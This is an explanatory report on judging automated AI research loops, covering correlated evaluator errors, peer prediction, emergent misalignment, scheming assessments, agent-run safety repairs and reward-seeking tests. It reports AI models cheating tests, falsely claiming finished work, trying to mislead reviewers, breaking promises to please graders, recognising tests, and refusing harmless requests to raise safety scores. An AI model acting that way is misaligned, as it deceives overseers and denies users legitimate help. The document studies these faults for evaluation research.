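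Models from different developers can also be similar. In Kohli's panel, the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models. An evaluator should therefore measure the overlap between two checkers instead of inferring it from who developed them.

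### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, estimates how accurate each checker is without using any known answers. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Take the majority vote on each question as a provisional answer.
2. Treat the provisional answers as true, and estimate how often each checker makes each kind of mistake.
3. Recalculate the provisional answers, giving more weight to the checkers that seem more accurate.
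4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The procedure needs checkers that are better than chance overall. It also assumes that, given the right answer to a question, the checkers make mistakes independently of one another.

A simple case shows why this second assumption matters. Suppose three checkers have the same accuracy, answer yes-or-no questions, and are equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is correct. If their errors are independent and each pair agrees on a share a of the questions, then

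accuracy = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

If checkers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, any two will agree on 68% of questions, and the formula will correctly estimate their accuracy at 80%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, any two will agree on 84% of questions, and the formula will estimate their accuracy at 91%, although it is still 80%. Three copies of one checker would agree on every question, so the formula would estimate their accuracy at 100% whatever it really was.

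The same problem occurs with real checkers. On Kohli's main task, the Dawid-Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote (72.0%). Its largest gain on any of four tasks was 0.8 points. Gorbett and colleagues used the method to estimate a maximum for how often two models accept the same false claim. On a set of film reviews, the true rate exceeded this estimate for 51 of 78 pairs of models.

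They also prove that agreement alone can't provide a useful maximum for shared errors. If two models both accept a claim and both reject its opposite, their answers look the same whether they are right or wrong. Consistency checks can provide a minimum because they can reveal some shared errors. If both models accept "61 is smaller than 72" and also "61 is larger than 72", both have made a mistake.

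Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the evaluator knows that their shared error rate is at least 6%, even without knowing any answers. The contradictions don't reveal the other four errors. In three of Gorbett and colleagues' data sets, typically between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models accepted were false, but contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false. This method would detect even fewer errors in models that have learned to avoid contradictions.

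### Rewarding reports without known answers

Peer prediction tries to get honest, careful reports from people or AI systems when nobody can check the answers. It rewards each reporter according to how well their report predicts someone else's. A simple payment for agreement would not work, since everyone could always report "good". One solution is to subtract the agreement that would occur anyway:

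reward = (agreement on the same item) − (agreement on different items)

Suppose half of a set of trained models are good, and two reviewers each judge 80% of them correctly, with independent errors. They agree on 68% of the models. One reviewer's verdict on one model matches the other's verdict on a different model 50% of the time. The average reward is the difference between these two rates, 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Reviewers who always say "good" match 100% of the time in both comparisons, so their reward is 0.

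Honest reporting can then be each reviewer's best strategy, provided that the other reviewer is also honest and the model's quality is the main thing linking their verdicts. Suppose instead that both reviewers ignore quality and approve any model whose report is longer than ten pages. If half the reports are that long, the reviewers always agree when they judge the same model, and their verdicts match 50% of the time when they judge different ones. Each reviewer earns 0.50, nearly three times the reward for honest work.

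People would probably have to agree in advance to base their reports on the same superficial feature. Two copies of one language model might do so without communicating, because both find that feature persuasive. Training them on the peer prediction reward would make this worse. Peer prediction therefore depends on independence, as the Dawid-Skene model does, and an evaluator should still check some of the reports against known answers.

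### What should be different in an independent pipeline?

The second pipeline should use a model from another family if one of similar accuracy is available. A much weaker model may disagree for bad reasons and miss more of the real errors. The grading in *Into the Unknown* fails this requirement because GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers.

The pipelines should also use different data where possible. If both download the same contaminated training set, they will show the same false gain. For a claim about a recipe, the second pipeline should collect its own training examples using the written rules. Fresh test data matter more when the claim is about one checkpoint, because its training data are already fixed.

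Whoever writes the second pipeline's code should not see the original code. This includes the grading code, because a shared grading library could give both pipelines the same wrong score. Separate code doesn't protect against a flawed description or a shared assumption. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten safety papers that all rely on one theory of how AI agents work. If the theory is wrong, all ten could fail.

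The test set should contain new questions, preferably from a different source. If two pipelines use the same 500 questions, they may agree only because of chance features of those questions, and both will miss skills that the questions don't cover.

Finally, the second pipeline should not be rewarded for confirming the result, and the loop should not have access to the second pipeline's verdicts during the search. Suppose the second pipeline wrongly approves 10% of bad models, and its errors are independent. If the loop can submit 20 bad models and keep any that pass, at least one will pass about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). Approval may then be almost no evidence that a model is good, even if it would be useful evidence for a single submission.

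The evaluator can test whether these precautions worked by giving both pipelines cases with known answers, including some with planted faults. If each pipeline is wrong on 10% of 200 cases, both should be wrong on about two of the same cases if their errors are independent, and on about 11 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. That difference is large enough to notice. The cases need to resemble the real work, since two systems may have different weaknesses in arithmetic but the same weakness in experimental design.

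This test becomes impractical when failures must be extremely rare. If each checker fails once in 10,000 cases, 200 cases will probably reveal no failures. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the highest levels of reliability, experiments cannot establish that separately written life-critical programs fail independently.

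## How can the safety of a model produced by an automated loop be judged?

A task score reveals almost nothing about whether a model deceives people or helps them cause harm, so an evaluator has to test safety separately. Most available safety tests don't require knowing how well people would have done the task.

### Routine training choices can change behaviour

Even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports this for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 after training on ordinary instructions. The damage was generally worse with a larger learning rate (bigger updates to the weights) and smaller batches (fewer examples per update). In *HyperSafe* (2026), LoRA fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful answers from 1–5% to 19–31%, depending on the benchmark. Shi and colleagues' loop also trained LoRA adapters and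 made its early gains by adjusting training settings of this kind.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example of two recipes with similar task scores and different behaviour. It studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Models completed 240 neutral sentences, including one about what they would do to someone who betrayed them. One model wrote that it would end the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 10.

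GPT-4o trained on insecure code scored 2.38 points worse on behaviour than a copy trained on secure code. Cutting the learning rate to 3% of the default shrank the gap to 0.56 points, while the model kept 97.7% of its skill at the task. A loop that selected by task score alone would have kept the default rate and therefore the worse behaviour.

Training length also mattered. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment. By the end, it scored 3.06 points worse than its control.

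Only two of 12 open models showed the effect with both training seeds. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, which is a reason to check for it at 550 billion. Stopping early also worked poorly when the training data consisted of reckless medical advice. A loop would not normally train a model to write insecure code, but it might accidentally encourage reward hacking. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which training on reward hacking caused similar problems without any harmful content.

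In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. This may not contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, because loss can keep falling after a model has mastered a task, so a gentler recipe could preserve the skill and still end with a higher loss. There is less evidence about the optimiser, the algorithm that calculates each update. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers had generally not explored the optimiser's effect on safety.

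Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the model already produces. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that earlier safety training could therefore act as a buffer against harmful behaviour, although in some environments it made such behaviour more likely. A loop that starts from a pretrained model would not have this buffer.

Training meant to improve behaviour can also have mixed effects. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested training that rewards consistent answers. On average, it reduced misbehaviour by 9.1 percentage points in models prone to reward hacking but increased it by 4.2 points in sycophantic models, which tell users what they want to hear. Results varied so much between runs that one good safety result is weak evidence that the training method is safe.

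### Why a safety assessment could be confidently wrong

These faults can at least be measured. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, consider the harder case of judging whether a model is scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They examine a plan in which AI agents do the research needed to align their more capable successors. The plan ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Developers need this estimate to be both reassuring and well calibrated.

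Their argument has five premises:

1. Producing the assessment involves hard-to-supervise tasks.
2. People, and agents trained on people's judgements, will make systematic errors on these tasks that reviewers don't notice.
3. Such errors will be harder to spot in AI research than in human research.
4. Even correct results can produce a wrong assessment if researchers combine them badly.
5. Developers can't rely on trial and error, because deploying a misaligned model could be catastrophic before anyone finds the mistake.

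They conclude that automated research could lead developers to deploy a dangerous model while believing it safe, even if no research agent is trying to sabotage the work.

The first premise is convincing for scheming. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what happens, so researchers have to use substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how much they reveal. The premise is less convincing for faults such as following instructions hidden in a web page, which an evaluator can test fairly directly.

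For the second premise, Bowkis and colleagues point to the history of science. Physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light, until experiments and relativity forced them to give it up. They also cite recent failures by AI models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples that it had finished. These failures show that models often produce misleading work, but not how much of it goes unnoticed, because all of them are errors that people caught.

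There are five reasons behind the third premise:

- **Optimisation pressure:** training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- **Alien mistakes:** agents may make errors that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file scheming_test.py, for example, and so reveal the test to the model taking it.
- **Correlated research:** agents with the same weights and training data tend to make the same mistakes.
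- **Volume:** agents can produce more research than people can review carefully.
- **Arguments people can't follow:** aligning a superhuman system may require concepts that no human reviewer understands.

The third premise is plausible but unproven. Earlier sections showed that correlated errors and excessive volume are already real problems, while the worry about incomprehensible arguments concerns future systems. But Bowkis and colleagues don't measure whether reviewers miss more serious errors in AI research than in human research, and some differences make AI research easier to check. An agent's developers can record every command it runs and easily repeat its experiments, which is rarely possible with a human researcher.

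A small calculation shows why the fourth premise matters. Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that a model is scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on one theory with a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming model would produce the same results as a safe one. The probability is then

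(0.1 + 0.9/1024) / (1.1 + 0.9/1024) ≈ 0.09

or 9%. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

The fifth premise is partly a matter of degree. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can experiment on weaker models and learn from mistakes there. But researchers can't confirm in advance that the lessons will still apply to a model capable of serious damage.

### Can people evaluate safety research as normal science?

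In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is more optimistic about much of this work and distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, they check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they also ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the data, and what the explanation predicts. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or long-range forecasting, they mostly have to think and argue, because no experiment or proof can settle the question in time.

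Carlsmith classes much alignment research as normal science, including the discovery that training a model on insecure code can cause wider misbehaviour. People have a good record of evaluating normal science. Alignment researchers also have unusually good access to what they study, since they can rerun a model, alter its training and examine its internals far faster than a biologist can run most experiments.

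This is a good reply to the claim that safety research in general is too hard to check, but it works less well for the overall assessment. Carlsmith acknowledges that combining varied evidence into an accurate estimate of risk is partly conceptual work, and that there may be no second chance after a mistake in it. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much of the job is conceptual. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that empirical work can produce safe AI researchers that match top human experts and could then help with the conceptual part.

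Carlsmith also separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A manager's code review might catch innocent bugs but miss ones an employee has deliberately hidden. If the manager has good reason to think the employee is honest, the same review is much more reassuring. Likewise, an evaluator can trust a loop's safety report more after learning what the agents' training rewarded and how they behaved on work that people could check.

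One way to study the process is to test how behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. If people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, and success would be some evidence about level 3. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm the final step, from level 2 to level 3, without being able to check level 3. Several successful earlier steps would still be better evidence than none, unless the model is deliberately behaving well only on the problems people can check. Carlsmith agrees that a scheming model could make this evidence misleading.

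### What happened when agents repaired ten known faults?

Chen and colleagues' August 2026 study deals with the more measurable part of the problem. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair ten faults, one at a time, in open models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each fault, the agents knew the names of the three to five benchmarks they were optimising for, but they never saw the questions and didn't know what the hidden test was.

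| Fault | What the model does wrong | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | Repeated pushback on false premises |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | An unfamiliar kind of disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | Tasks that involve using tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful actions to gain an advantage | New games from the same benchmark |
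| Deception | Contradicts its own beliefs under pressure | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | Stories about people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | Cases under EU data protection law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the user's goal | Choices in text adventures |
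| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the visible benchmarks. For all ten faults, the leaderboard's top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. This is good evidence that the agents did more than fit the benchmarks, though the hidden tests for power seeking and privacy came from benchmarks the agents were also optimising for.

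Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential for judging safety. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, that method closed −11.9% and 2.0% of the gap, so it made the model worse on the first and barely changed it on the second.

#### Did the repairs damage other abilities?

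Chen and colleagues rejected any method that caused a clear drop in scores on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or instruction following. A drop counted as clear if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the original model's.

All ten chosen methods passed the check, but the instruction-following score dropped in every case, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of the faults. With only 200 questions, the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but ten out of ten would happen by chance only about once in a thousand if the comparisons were independent. The repairs therefore probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions, and Anthropic's statement that they worked "without degrading capabilities" is too strong.

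#### What did the Petri audits find?

Petri is an open-source tool in which one AI model audits another through conversation. In this study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a scenario, talked to the target model for one, three or five turns, and rated the worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. To test for jailbreaks, the auditor might hide a harmful request inside a role-play, and a clear refusal would score 1.

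The trained models scored better than the untrained ones on almost every fault and conversation length. The audits are more convincing than the hidden tests because the researchers had used the hidden tests to choose which method to audit. But the auditor, the judge and the agents were all Claude models, so they may share blind spots.

The audits also showed less improvement than the benchmarks. In one deception run, the agents closed 82% of the gap on the visible benchmarks. The chosen method reduced the Petri score from 7.5 to about 5.7, which is 28% of the way to a perfect 1, though the two scales measure different things, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. A method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, so much of the later benchmark progress may not have made the model any more honest in conversation. One of the worst methods that still improved on the benchmarks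 scored 8.1, which is worse than no training.

Like the gains on the hidden tests, those on the audits largely persisted in models up to 4.7 times as large.

#### How did the agents compare with people?

In the comparison with 28 researchers described earlier, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference to their results.

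In Anthropic's headline comparison for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers. Anthropic says the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead. Unlike the agents, the people had no chance to revise their ideas. The comparison suggests that agents are a cheap source of good methods, but it doesn't show that the resulting models are safe, because both sides were trying to improve the same benchmarks.

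A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a lucky score. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the chosen methods came from these 39 attempts. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but later models might not.

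### Two week-long runs on larger models

Repairing one fault could make another worse, so Chen and colleagues also ran two searches that targeted ten kinds of harm at once. The list differed from the original ten and included self-harm, harassment and child safety. Twelve agents worked on GLM-4-32B and another twelve on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, each group for a week. Each agent had eight high-end chips, and Petri audited every submitted model in 548 conversations.

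| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Petri score before training | 6.20 | 6.54 |
| Mean Petri score of the best accepted model | 4.92 | 4.30 |
| Submissions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Submissions rejected for side effects | 73 | 90 |

Chen and colleagues compared each model only with its version from before the agents trained it. They had no human team and no separate hidden benchmark, and the Petri audit that guided the search also measured its success. They audited the models again for the final scores, which helps to reduce the effect of luck. But if a method exploited a quirk of the auditor or the judge, it would do so again in the second audit. The improvement may well be real, since Petri's results had agreed with separate benchmarks in the smaller study, but its size is much less certain.

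An average can also hide weak areas. The best accepted 32B model closed 54% of the gap on sexual content but only 9% on helping with harmful activities. It was safer than before on all ten measures, yet its mean score was near the middle of Petri's scale.

The easiest way to improve the score was to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The highest-scoring 32B submission beat the best accepted model on nine of the ten harms, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too much. Excessive refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections for the 32B model and 84 of the 90 for the 72B model.

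Both winners barely passed the refusal check. The 32B winner's rating was 1.047, slightly worse than the limit of 1.024, and it passed only because its margin of error included the limit. When a loop picks the highest scorer from hundreds of submissions, and refusing more raises the score, the winner will tend to be one that barely passed, perhaps by luck. An evaluator should test the winner again on a fresh set of harmless requests.

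Claude Sonnet 5's work on the early Opus 4.8 checkpoint had the same weakness, because it optimized for Petri and was also scored by Petri. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The released model was presumably at a disadvantage, because nobody had selected it from over 50 attempts on this audit.

### Does training teach a model to please its grader?

A model might behave well in an audit because it has good values, or because it expects good behaviour to earn a high score. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these explanations while the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them:

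1. Write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, which say that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty.
2. Write a matching set that swaps the two preferences.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

If the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model gives more weight to what the grader wants than to what the leadership wants. The documents describe what each party wants but not how AI models behave, so they give the model no behaviour to imitate.

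Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to checkpoints from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then either keep that promise or break it to finish the job.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task completed | Broke it when it believed the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
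|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A similar change appeared in a second task, about falsifying reports, and in a test of harmless coding habits, such as using single or double quotation marks, across 14 sets of tasks. The grader's influence grew during training, while the balance between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less. This makes it unlikely that the change came only from later checkpoints learning the documents better.

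The researchers also tried the method on three models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but often failed for the model trained to please users. The increase during o3's training was weaker on some coding tasks than on others. These results come from a single run without safety training, so they don't show how the released o3 would behave.

Højmark and colleagues' findings matter for any loop that selects models by score, though they didn't study automated research loops. A model that tries to satisfy the grader can score as well as one that does what its developers intend, and may score higher if the grader is flawed, so selecting by score doesn't favour the intended behaviour. Training on reward hacking strengthened the tendency to satisfy the grader in the two models they tested. For one coding habit, the average shift towards the grader rose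 from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. A loop that accidentally rewards hacks could therefore produce a model whose good behaviour in audits is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

### Assessing a model without a human baseline

Suppose an automated loop produces a model with 550 billion parameters, and no person has trained a model for the same task. An evaluator can still learn a lot about the loop's model from four kinds of evidence.

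The evaluator can start by running the same safety tests on the model and its starting checkpoint, and reporting each fault separately. The evaluator can also test checkpoints from the middle of training, as Schreiber and Goldstein did, because an earlier one may be nearly as capable as the final model and much safer. Comparing the final model with its starting checkpoint shows what training changed, but not whether the result is acceptable. If the starting checkpoint already deceived users, an equally deceptive final model would show no change. And if the loop started from a pretrained model, almost any post-training might look like an improvement, so a developer's released model would set a higher standard.

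The evaluator needs audits that the loop has never had access to, and the loop must not receive the results while it searches. The auditor and judge should come from different developers than the loop's agents, and the scenarios should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Even a perfect result can't rule out rare failures. The audits may also miss faults that nobody thought to look for, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

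Højmark and colleagues' method can help with that last problem, and it needs no human result because it compares two copies of the same model. Telling the model what the grader rewards is less reliable. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised such a prompt as a test and sided with the user. For open models, they trained small LoRA adapters on about 20 million tokens, which should take much less compute than repeating the original training. The method still measures behaviour only on the kinds of task in the test.

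Inspecting the data, code and logs can reveal problems that don't appear in conversation, such as that the model was rewarded for passing tests by any means, or that the agents discarded runs with poor safety results. Chen and colleagues had a model check each method's code against its written description, and it would be worth doing the same with a model from another developer. However, *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites findings that as few as 100 benign examples can severely weaken a model's safeguards, and filters for toxic content wouldn't flag them. It is therefore easier to find a reason to distrust a model through inspection than to establish that it is safe.

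Finally, outsiders should choose and run some of the tests. They have less reason to want a good result and may look for different problems. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organisation, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest recorded cheating rate of any public model METR had tested in that setup. But outsiders usually have less time and access than the developer, and they can't inspect runs that the developer doesn't disclose. They may also repeat the developer's mistakes if they use the same public benchmarks and AI judges.

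An evaluator combining this evidence into an overall safety assessment should write down what each result assumes. Three audits that assume the model doesn't know it is being tested could all fail if it does know, so the evaluator should estimate the risk again without that assumption. The remaining uncertainty may be tolerable if the model can do little harm. If the model could cause a catastrophe by scheming, the four kinds of evidence can reveal danger, but current methods can't reliably show that the risk is low.

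## What should a forecaster conclude when told that a loop closes?

A forecaster who learns only that a loop closes should become slightly more confident that its output is good. This is weak evidence about cost and almost no evidence that AI progress will start to speed itself up.

These questions are easy to confuse because people use the same words for different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists "closing the loop" as a future stage, in which agents build and train models themselves. Shi and colleagues use the phrase for something that has already happened, post-training a model from a setup that people had written. "Recursive self-improvement" is just as loose. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some leading companies apply it to any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve it for fully autonomous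 work.

### Four separate claims

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| The loop closes | Logs of every human intervention, and the number of attempts | One finished model |
| Its output is competitive | A hidden test, with a human result from a known budget | A score on the test that the loop optimised |
| It is cheaper or faster than people | Total cost, including preparation, failed runs and checking | The cost of the winning run |
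| Each improved system is better at making the next improvement | Old and new systems doing the same improvement job on the same budget | A series of rising scores |

The other three claims don't follow from the fact that a loop closes. A loop could run without human help and produce a bad model, or match people at ten times the price. It could also beat people cheaply without getting any better at research. Shi and colleagues' loop, for example, trained a model to solve puzzles, and that model took no part in planning the next round.

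Few reports give the figures needed for a claim about cost. The EvoTrainer paper (Chen et al.) is a partial exception. In its bug-fixing experiments, the human-designed line of models used more training steps and GPU-hours than the automated one but scored lower. This is decent evidence that the loop used compute efficiently. It doesn't show that the whole process was cheaper, because GPU-hours leave out the agent's model usage and the time people spent supervising it.

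AI companies' own danger thresholds also combine several of these claims. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) describes two. OpenAI's highest threshold covers fully automated AI research, and one sign of it would be sustained improvements across model generations in a fifth of the time equivalent work took in 2024. Google DeepMind's threshold is the full automation of a team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. A report that a loop closes couldn't by itself show that a company had crossed either threshold.

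### How much should a bare report change a forecast?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × P(report if competitive) / P(report if not competitive)

All the probabilities in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 30% chance that a loop's output is competitive with what people would have produced. If it is, there is a 90% chance that the authors will report closure. If it isn't, the chance is still 70%, because a loop can easily finish without producing anything good. Then

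(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.90 / 0.70) ≈ 0.55

Odds of 0.55 to 1 are a probability of about 36%, so the report adds only six percentage points.

Now suppose that the forecaster, again starting from 30%, learns that the loop's model beat a human team's model on a hidden test, and that the graders didn't know which was which. A competitive model might have a 50% chance of winning, since it could also narrowly lose, and an uncompetitive one a 5% chance:

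(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.50 / 0.05) ≈ 4.3

This is a probability of about 81%. A good loop is much less likely to produce the blind win than the closure report, but the blind win is stronger evidence because a bad loop would so rarely produce it.

The 70% figure is the most open to dispute. Someone who thinks running a loop at 550 billion parameters is very hard might say that only 30% of uncompetitive loops would finish. The closure report would then raise the forecast to 56%. But if people have already written a working setup, finishing is easier and the original 70% is more reasonable.

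### What does a missing score imply?

Authors choose what to publish, so a forecaster should also consider what they left out. Suppose that authors who report closure would include a score 80% of the time if the output was competitive and 30% of the time if it wasn't (again, invented numbers). A missing score is then 20% likely in the first case and 70% likely in the second:

0.55 × (0.20 / 0.70) ≈ 0.16

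The probability falls to about 14%, less than half the forecaster's initial 30%. So a report that a loop closes can lower the forecaster's estimate if it doesn't include a score.

The drop is much smaller if the authors had no good way to measure quality. If they would omit a score 85% of the time with a competitive model and 95% of the time otherwise, the forecast falls only from 36% to 33%. The runs at 120 and 550 billion parameters are between these cases, because they had no human baseline but still allowed a before-and-after comparison.

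Companies sometimes have reasons to withhold good results too. In 2026 METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the confidential details might help its competitors move faster.

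*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case where a company's public statement sounded more modest than its private one. In August, Anthropic publicly reported a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. Its private central estimate was just below twofold, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers could have taken it to mean a much smaller speed-up. A missing result from a company with trade secrets is therefore weaker evidence of failure than a missing result from researchers who want attention for their method.

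### Why closure still matters

The best argument for taking closure seriously is that it removes an engineering obstacle. Large training runs fail for mundane reasons such as crashed jobs, incompatible data formats and lost checkpoints, and a loop must get past these problems to produce competitive models. Shi and colleagues estimate that post-training a 30-billion-parameter model carries very roughly a hundred times the infrastructure burden of experiments with 124 million parameters.

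Shi and colleagues argue that any system worth calling recursively self-improving must eventually be able to post-train a frontier-class model from start to finish. This condition seems necessary, but it is far from sufficient. They also say they don't read their result as evidence that recursive self-improvement is close to solved.

Closure can put an upper limit on the cost of a run if the authors state their budget. If a loop finishes for $2 million, a company with $100 million to spend can afford about 50 such runs. Shi and colleagues state no budget for their larger runs, so those reports provide no such limit.

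A single success shows that the steps the loop covers can be done without human labour. This refutes the view that some step in post-training always requires a person's judgement. It also means a company could expand this kind of work by buying more chips instead of hiring, though whether it would want to depends on the quality of the output.

### Why it may matter less than it seems

People often do much of the work before the loop starts, as they did for Shi and colleagues' system. If every new task needs weeks of such preparation, human labour is still a bottleneck. Authors could help readers judge this by reporting the hours of preparation and trying the same setup on an unfamiliar task.

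Unreported failures are another problem. Suppose a loop finishes only 20% of the time, and its developers try it ten times. The chance that they get at least one complete run to report is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A reader who sees only that run can't distinguish this loop from one that always finishes.

Srikanth and colleagues show how to report this better. In their eight-day run of AIDE², described earlier, the system accepted seven improvements. They also disclose that it accepted only two and four in two further complete runs, for an average of 4.3 across the three. A forecaster who knew only about the first run would expect too much from the next one.

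A loop that closes on a task with a clear score may be useless on a task without one. Agents have so far done badly on open research questions, where they have to decide what is worth measuring.

### Would automated research speed itself up?

In 2025, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth used a model of software progress that makes this question more precise. "Software" here means everything about AI except the chips, such as training algorithms and the code that runs the models. Doubling its quality might mean that the same chips can run twice as many equally capable AI researchers. The return parameter, r, is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles.

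Suppose AI does all the research, and the number of chips stays fixed. Each doubling of software quality then makes research twice as fast. But ideas also get harder to find, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. Dividing the extra effort by the extra speed gives

time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the later ones take:

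| Return parameter r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Above a threshold of one, progress keeps accelerating without new chips, at least until software approaches some physical limit. Below it, progress slows even though AI does all the work.

In every row, each system does research twice as fast as the one before. So even good evidence that improved systems are better researchers wouldn't show that progress will accelerate, because that also depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder.

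A closed loop shows that AI can supply the research effort, which the model already assumes. It doesn't establish the value of r, because a loop could close with r at 0.5 or at 2. To estimate r, researchers would have to record the effort and the gain over several rounds, on a scale where equal steps mean equal improvements. The four leaderboard gains in Shi and colleagues' campaign can't be used to estimate r, because a point on a puzzle test isn't a known fraction of a doubling, and the later gains were within the noise.

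### Does computing power limit progress?

A common objection is that faster researchers would still have to wait for their experiments. Suppose a project takes one week of thinking and coding and three weeks of training. Even infinitely fast agents would only cut the project from four weeks to three, a 1.33-fold speed-up. The model in the previous section would then be too optimistic, because it treats extra research labour as a full substitute for extra chips.

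The usual reply is that the three weeks aren't fixed, because good researchers waste fewer experiments and can learn more from small ones. People disagree about how much this helps. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes an Anthropic estimate that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what the company observed. Redwood takes this to mean speeding up staff about 40-fold, but guesses that fivefold would be enough.

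If progress is proportional to labour raised to a power β, with computing power fixed, these views imply quite different values:

5^β = 2 gives β ≈ 0.43, and 40^β = 2 gives β ≈ 0.19

Ten times as much research labour would then make progress 2.7 times as fast by Redwood's guess, or 1.5 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate. Both values are based more on judgement than on measurement.

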